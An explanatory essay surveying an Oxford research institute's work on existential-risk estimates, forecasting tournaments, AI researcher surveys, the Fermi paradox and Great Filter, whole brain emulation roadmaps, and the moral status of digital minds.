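Toby Ord explained his approach in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He started with scientists' estimates where they existed. Astronomers put the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next century, they put it at no more than a hundredth of that, because they have tracked the known asteroids of that size. But astronomers can't calculate whether humanity would survive an impact, so Ord had to use his judgement even for asteroids.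 For AI, he put the chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50 per cent, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20 per cent, which gives a combined chance of 1 in 10.

He rated engineered pandemics over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because evolution doesn't select germs for killing all their hosts, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might aim to do that. His figure for natural pandemics relies partly on the fossil bound. He thought modern travel had made them more dangerous and modern medicine less so, and that the net effect was hard to judge.

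For this total, Ord assumed that people would respond as the dangers became clearer. If they mostly kept ignoring the dangers, he would put the risk at about 1 in 3.

If the risks are independent, the individual estimates combine to about 18 per cent, close to 1 in 6. Without AI, they combine to about 9 per cent. The 1 in 6 figure therefore depends heavily on the estimate for AI, which has no past record to support it. Two other large estimates cover miscellaneous and unknown dangers. The total for natural risks has reasonable support, but even if it were ten times higher, the overall figure would barely change.

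In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Some developments had lowered pandemic risk and others had raised it. Researchers had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI might help people make biological weapons.

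Ord's view of AI risk was also mixed. Companies were racing each other, but governments had started to pay attention. He took some comfort from language models, which were not inherently agents that pursue goals and had learned a great deal about human values from text. He also thought their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote that text. The arguments about agents and a plateau in ability are now weaker, because by late 2026 companies routinely used language models as agents, and AI had proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

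### Superforecasters and experts

One person's estimates are hard to check, so it helps to compare them with those of a group. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these median estimates for the period to 2100:

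| Group | Global catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Commenters who had taken part mentioned hurried notes, slow replies and a format that made it hard to discuss disagreements in depth.

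Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The form of the question can affect estimates even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested it.

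By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. The experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Both groups had overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

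The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. More accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The results are evidence against the view that AI was safe this century because progress would be slow, but they provide little evidence about the view that progress would be rapid and humans would stay in control.

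### Asking AI researchers

The institute had been collecting AI researchers' opinions for years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of participants at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited authors. About 170 people replied, fewer than a third of those invited. They estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

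Katja Grace and colleagues, some of them at the institute, then surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported 352 replies, which together gave an even chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about machines taking over every occupation, the same chance came at 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the gap is far too large to explain by the difference in meaning.

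The same problem appeared in the 2023 follow-up, whose 2,778 respondents gave even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, which shows how quickly such opinions can change.

The 2023 survey also included several questions about extinction. For one, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

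Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. The gap may partly reflect that the audience had chosen to attend, that the wording differed slightly, and that AI had advanced between the two surveys. The institute's 2008 survey also questioned the audience at an event about catastrophe, so it probably had some of the same self-selection bias.

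The older surveys' forecasts of AI progress now look too slow in many areas. Grace's respondents in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but chatbots could do so by the end of 2022. By late 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. They had not taken over most human jobs, many of which involve physical work, so the median dates could still turn out to be roughly right. But the surveys gave little indication that AI would do original mathematics before it could do much housework.

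### Are such figures worth having?

Critics call these numbers false precision. A figure like "1 in 6" looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without the warnings or adjust their own guesses towards it. Ord answered that it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them "serious" without explaining whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that doing nothing is also a choice, so risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

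The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, shows that a decision can rely on an estimate of extinction risk that few people would think of as a forecast. To decide how much weight to give future generations, the review assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. That amounts to 9.5 per cent over a century, which is higher than the median expert's estimate in the 2022 tournament.

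Refusing to act also implies a figure. Suppose a country of 60 million people normally pays up to £2 million to save a life. A £1 billion programme would be worthwhile if it saved 500 lives in expectation, which it would do by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 120,000. If the country rejects the programme on grounds of cost, it is acting as if the reduction is smaller than that, even if no official has written down a probability.

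This is a good reply to anyone who wants to avoid numbers altogether, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. In the example, it hardly matters whether the risk is 1 per cent, as the superforecasters thought, or 6 per cent, as the experts did, because the programme would need to remove only a tiny fraction of either. It is harder to tell whether the programme would remove even that much, and none of these estimates measures its effect.

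The exact figures matter more when people must choose between dangers. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about 7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Existential catastrophe and extinction are slightly different outcomes, but that can't explain such a large disagreement. A funder who relied on Ord's estimates would spend money very differently from one who relied on the superforecasters'.

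## How far could a civilisation spread, and why do we see no others?

The institute studied aliens because their absence may be evidence about humanity's own prospects. The Milky Way is about 10 billion years old, and even fairly slow ships could settle all of it within a billion years, yet we see no sign that anyone has. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

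Robin Hanson, one of the institute's associates, took the absence of visible civilisations as a warning. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the stars: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, large-brained animals that use tools, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonies. Nothing we can see appears to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

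If the filter lies behind us, perhaps because life almost never starts, humanity has already been lucky enough to pass it. If the earlier steps are easy, nearly every civilisation at our stage must fail to spread, and we should expect to fail too. Bostrom therefore wrote in 2008 that he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. Independent life on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, which would make a filter ahead of us more likely. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports his argument that the filter would have to be worse than the fall of Rome, since Europe recovered from that in about a thousand years. *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* argues that the self-indication assumption also favours a filter ahead of us, because more civilisations would reach our stage if the filter came later.

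The argument assumes that some surviving civilisations would spread if it were technically possible. Hanson thought a few willing colonists would be enough, even if everyone else preferred to stay at home.

### Six hours of sunlight

Exploratory engineering, a method associated with Drexler, uses known physics to work out what future technology could do. It is much better at showing that a machine is possible than at showing when or whether anyone could build it.

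In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used the method to ask how hard it would be to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task people can perform. Since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, they supposed that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build a factory, then more probes.

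The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, built with material from Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface would power the first mining, and the collectors made from that material would power more. Even if each batch took five years to process and put into orbit, the swarm would grow exponentially and use up Mercury in about 31 years.

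Fixed launchers would fire the probes, which would need rockets only to slow down at the other end. The choice of rocket limits the speed:

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

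Distant galaxies are only slightly harder to reach than near ones, because a probe coasts most of the way. The expansion of the universe limits how far probes can go, because it carries the farthest galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,000 years with these rockets, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

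The design is most vulnerable to dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40 probes for each galaxy. Losses grow exponentially with the amount of dust, and with ten times as much, the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that settlement beyond our local group of galaxies would then be problematic.

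If humans could do this, older civilisations could have done it already. A civilisation that launched probes 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. With faster probes and an earlier start, the number rises to 388 million. An explanation of the silence therefore has to cover far more than the Milky Way. For example, if aliens stay at home by choice, every faction in all of those civilisations must have made the same choice, including any religious group with a reason to expand and any minority with a reason to escape.

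### Dissolving the paradox

Including millions of other galaxies makes the lack of visible aliens more surprising only if we had good reason to expect aliens. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that we did not. The usual expectation comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets where life starts, the share of planets with life where intelligence develops, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and how long they stay detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor.

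A toy example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that nine factors determine the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star, and that all we know about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying nine of these gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is

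e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy because a minority of very crowded galaxies pull it up, but the median is only about 9. If just three of the nine factors are each a tenth of the best guess, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.1.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the Drake equation itself. They first recombined published guesses for each factor at random, then replaced these with their own ranges. Finally, they updated the result using different accounts of what astronomers have failed to find. They counted us as alone in the galaxy if the expected number of civilisations was below one.

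| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| … and no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| … and nobody within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| … and no civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| … and nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

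Radio searches hardly change the answer because they have covered so little of the sky. The large jump in the last row depends on assuming that civilisations would normally settle the galaxy and that we would notice.

The result also weakens Hanson's warning. When an estimate turns out too high, we have most likely overestimated the factor we know least about, which here is the origin of life. In the last row, the median estimate of the share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilisations hardly changes. On these estimates, the silence is mostly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

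### How much depends on the origin of life?

Sandberg and colleagues modelled the rate at which life starts as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The curve is so wide that, despite this high median, about 42 per cent of the probability lies below one origin per 10 billion planets. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41 per cent.

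They defended the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude by comparing the origin of life to a blind search through possible molecules, which could take longer than the age of the universe by hundreds of orders of magnitude. But chemistry may offer shortcuts, as it does when proteins fold in seconds. If the standard deviation were only 5 orders of magnitude, the chance of being alone in the galaxy, before looking at the sky, would fall to about 30 per cent, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe would fall from 38 per cent to roughly 1 per cent. Even modest uncertainty about how life begins therefore makes an empty galaxy unsurprising, but an empty observable universe is likely to be a surprise unless that uncertainty is extreme.

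The model also treats the factors as independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that strong enough correlations affect the Great Filter argument. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects.

### Are the aliens waiting?

A year earlier, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) had suggested that we may see no other civilisations because the old ones are aestivating, the summer equivalent of hibernating. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The cosmic background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a floor about 10³⁰ times lower. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much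 as possible could gather its resources early, switch itself off until then, and get up to 10³⁰ times as much computing from the same energy.

The hypothesis requires that such civilisations arose long before us, spread widely, agreed on a plan, can hold their territory, and are almost invisible while they wait. Sleepers should want to stop natural processes from wasting what they plan to use later, so the hypothesis also predicts that we should see less of that waste than physics would lead us to expect.

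Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a flaw in the hypothesis's physics. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and his co-authors had assumed that it must go into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of other places to put it. Any two objects at different temperatures can absorb disorder until their temperatures are equal, and the number of bits that can be erased this way doesn't depend on how cold space is. Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such temperature difference. Until then, it has reason to stay active and seize as much of the universe as it can. This removes the motive for waiting that made the hypothesis interesting, although aliens could still be quiet for some other reason.

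### Was intelligence a fluke?

Brandon Carter, who helped to develop the doomsday argument, noticed in 1983 that intelligence appeared late in Earth's habitable period. Life has existed for about 4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so it would be odd if they took similar lengths of time. Carter proposed that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, because it requires one or more very unlikely "hard steps". It would then evolve in time on only a few planets, by luck, and usually near the end of their habitable periods.

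Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar nearly always fails, but in the rare successes the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes. Survivors therefore can't tell how hard a hard step was from how long it took.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues put Carter's argument into a statistical model with up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For the expected time of each, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude between about the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years. In a version without sexual reproduction, these starting assumptions gave a 27 per cent probability that intelligence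 had more than a 1 per cent chance of arising on Earth in time. Adding the fossil dates lowered that probability to 0.2 per cent.

The fossils help rule out fast transitions, but they cannot distinguish slow ones from astronomically slow ones, so the model's answer there depends on its starting assumptions. The paper presenting the model shares two authors with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and uses the same comparison with protein folding, so the two papers are not independent support for each other. Still, to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of arising, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to assume from the start that no expected transition time was above about 40 billion years. They accept that the self-indication assumption would greatly undermine their result.

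Their model can be tested. Finding a second, independent origin of life would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare. Red dwarf stars last about a trillion years, which would give evolution far more time, so the model predicts that their planets are at least 10,000 times less hospitable than Earth. Otherwise, we would expect to find ourselves on one of them.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of our late arrival. Geologists can suggest several things that would have delayed us, though Carter had found it hard to think of any. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history to date had passed. On this view, each major transition may have happened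 fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

Supporters of hard steps point out that some transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that the first lineage to succeed may have shut out later ones, or that others may have died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into the machinery of photosynthesis just once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors appear to have done it again, roughly 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known today, so a similar ancient group could easily have died out without leaving a record.

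Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they concede that the rise of oxygen could itself have been unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions could not happen until oxygen rose. This made faster transition rates more plausible, but it still gave a probability of over 60 per cent to rates at which intelligence has less than a one in a trillion chance of arising. That figure again depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Telescopes may provide better evidence, because if Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

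Such a discovery would make Hanson's warning relevant again. If planets like ours regularly produce intelligent life, something else must explain the silence, possibly a filter ahead of us.

### Loud aliens and quiet ones

Another possibility is that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) define loud aliens as those that expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and call their simple model of them "grabby". If intelligence takes several hard steps and many planets stay habitable for much longer than Earth, most civilisations should appear far later than we did. Grabby aliens would explain why we are early, because once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space. Any species that sees an empty sky must therefore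 have arisen before then. According to Sandberg, the model suggests that the universe is about halfway through the change from empty to settled.

The model assumes that there are hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute, and that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the second assumption. If machines spread without harvesting the energy of whole galaxies, astronomers could miss them, and a natural-looking sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. The paper recommends looking for faint signs of technology and for alien objects in our solar system, for example in images of the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg had already conceded in 2013 that settling the galaxy discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly.

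The institute pursued many of these questions in a programme called Grand Futures, which looked for the physical limits on what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve. One question was whether the expansion of the universe will eventually favour attackers or defenders, which affects how long such a civilisation could survive. Most of the results were to appear in Sandberg's book of the same name, which was still unpublished when he wrote the institute's final report in 2024.

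## Could minds run on computers, and what would we owe them?

Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ possible lives assumed that minds can run on computers, as did much of the institute's other work on the far future. In May 2007 the institute brought specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to Oxford for two days to discuss what it would take to copy a human brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, but left personal identity and ethics for later.

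*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. It illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

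### From brain to software

To emulate a brain, technicians would first preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Most people at the workshop thought the images would need to show details about 5 nanometres across, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Software would then line up the images, trace each neuron through them, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimate how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

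Researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, as long as they knew what its parts are, how they connect and how each responds to its neighbours. But this works only if a model can leave out everything below some level of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. One computer can emulate another's logic without modelling the currents in its chips, but a model of a turbulent fluid can't leave out the tiny eddies, because they affect the large ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation may never be feasible.

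Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules to quantum physics, and estimated the computing needed to emulate a human brain at eight of them. The dates are when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power, based on trends in ordinary computers and in supercomputers.

| Level | What the model includes | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Super-computers |
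|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
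| 9 | Positions of complexes in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll, workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

Some of the numbers look wrong. At level 4, 10¹⁵ connections would each need 10 operations at each of 1,000 time steps a second. That makes 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the figure in the table. The supercomputer dates seem to start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million. By the roadmap's own price formula, $1 million would buy enough power for level 5 in about 2041, eight years later than the table suggests. The mid-century forecast still holds after this correction. It also holds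 for a billion-dollar project using ordinary hardware, which would have enough power by about 2049.

### The record since 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that raw computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold the field back. Computing power has turned out to be the smaller problem. Their level 4 estimate implies about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a mouse, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the requirement nearer 10¹⁴. A single advanced graphics chip can supply that, but it has less than a third of the memory needed. The roadmap estimated that storing a complete set of images of a human brain would take a billion terabytes, which has held up well against the 2025 estimate of 2 to 2.8 billion.

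In 2008, scientists had mapped the whole nervous system of only one animal, the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They have since completely mapped the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord. The cost of mapping each neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion, $8.6 trillion.

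Most of the cost of mapping brains has been human labour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors another $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer AI methods have brought correction costs close to imaging costs. Even so, the largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, and the largest human sample is less than a millionth of the brain.

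Emulating a brain also takes more than a wiring diagram. Computer models based on the fly's connections have successfully predicted how its neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. But electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another, so researchers also need recordings from living animals. The most complete simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and they are usually too slow to catch individual signals.

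In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. An article on the State of Brain Emulation Report website acknowledges that critics can still complain that there is no convincing digital worm. It adds that the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Sandberg and Bostrom did identify the right uncertainty when they asked how much of a neuron's function researchers could deduce from a scan, which is still unknown.

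Sandberg writes that many of the workshop's speculative ideas are now practical, which is true of mapping insect brains but not of emulating them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. The report is partly an appeal to funders, so the date may be optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, which fits the roadmap's forecast but also a much later date.

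AI that does not copy a brain has advanced much faster than brain emulation. The ethical questions that the institute first asked about emulations now arise for these systems too.

### Does running a mind twice double the experience?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two computers running exactly the same conscious program, with the same inputs, would produce two experiences that feel identical or one experience with two physical bases. He called the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

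If the program is in pain, the answer determines whether running a second copy adds suffering. Under Unification it does not, so torturing somebody would do no extra harm if an exact copy of their brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom found this implausible. He added that an infinite universe would contain every possible human brain state by chance, so under Unification nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

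He also thought Unification would undermine science. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If that is the true value, some observers in an infinite universe will still read 3.1 degrees because their instruments are faulty, but far more will read 2.7. Under Unification, each distinct experience exists only once, so the correct reading would be no more common than the mistaken one and would no longer be evidence for the true temperature.

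The ethical argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because infinity also creates a problem for ethics under Duplication, where one more pain would not change an infinite total. The argument about a single copy does not have this weakness.

Bostrom then asked when one mind becomes two. He imagined splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise with an insulating sheet, then moving the halves apart. He argued that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Until then, current blocked in one half would flow through the other, but afterwards each half could respond independently to different inputs. By this reasoning, a backup server that separately runs the same suffering mind doubles the suffering, whereas spare components whose outputs merge at every step do not.

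Bostrom imagined a computer whose components each give the right output 99 per cent of the time but, on one lucky run, make no mistakes. It goes through the same steps as a reliable computer. If the components' outputs were completely random, the same sequence would be a coincidence and not a computation. Bostrom saw no plausible point between these extremes where experience would suddenly vanish, so he proposed that its quantity falls gradually as the components become less reliable. A machine might have 0.85 of an experience. It would feel exactly the same as a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical ones.

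### Minds with stronger claims than ours

If digital minds can have welfare, they might gain far more of it from the same resources than people do. Shulman and Bostrom call such minds super-beneficiaries in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They distinguish them from super-patients, whose moral status is higher than a human's, so that equal suffering would count for more. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might one day build such a being.

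"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways digital minds could gain more well-being than humans from the same resources. Some would allow many more minds to exist, since people can copy software as fast as they can supply hardware, and each mind could need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Other ways involve changing what the mind is like. For example, human pleasures fade with repetition, and a designer could remove that limit from a digital mind.

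The best human pleasures may also be weaker than the worst pains. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection would have favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. A designed mind might feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

The argument also works on other theories of well-being, though it still assumes that machines can have well-being. If a good life means getting what you want, a mind that wanted only that there be at least fourteen stars would already have what it wants. If a good life requires knowledge, friendship or achievement, digital minds might have more of those too.

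A digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running a mind twice as fast needs about twice the hardware, at least at first, so speed does not reduce the computing needed for each subjective year. Speed still matters because the extra years go to a mind that already exists, so even people who see no value in creating new lives would have to count them.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom's list of routes mixes two kinds of claim. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but their first route is that digital minds could outnumber us, and a billion minds could do that with only ordinary needs. Their abstract separates the two cases, but the difference matters to anyone who denies that many small claims can add up to outweigh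 a large one.

A simple utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most people reject that, but more widely accepted principles also cause problems. Suppose a country pays each of its 50 million citizens a basic income of $20,000, and 950 million digital citizens then join. The same budget now provides $1,000 each, which may be plenty for a program but is too little for a human. The newcomers also have 95 per cent of the votes. The country would have to give up equal treatment, restrict the copying of digital minds or accept that humans will lose their income and political power.

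Shulman and Bostrom ask what governments would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Governments would probably limit births or require parents to deposit money for each child's support. If people could clone themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their clones. Applying similar rules to digital minds would then not be discrimination. The comparison works better for limits on copying than for limits on voting, because a copy that already exists did not choose to be made.

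Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds could be vastly richer than today's. The bargain would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it, but those minds would consent because their makers had designed them to.

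### Rules for a shared society

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) turned such ideas into a long list of tentative claims. They proposed that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, though the two may still need different rules, for example about reproduction. An AI that can give informed consent should not have to work without it, but consent is not enough, because a developer could design a mind to agree to misery. They also suggested that developers could keep copies of early AI systems, so that people could later compensate those systems for restrictions that safety had required.

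Bostrom and Shulman's most troubling proposal is to let society inspect any hardware capable of running a digital mind, which they think is necessary because somebody could imprison or torture such a mind inside a private computer. They suggest using a digital inspector that reports crimes and forgets everything else it saw. This might protect privacy better than a human inspector would, but whoever controlled the inspectors would have much the same power as the government in Bostrom's vulnerable world.

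### Which AI systems might be conscious?

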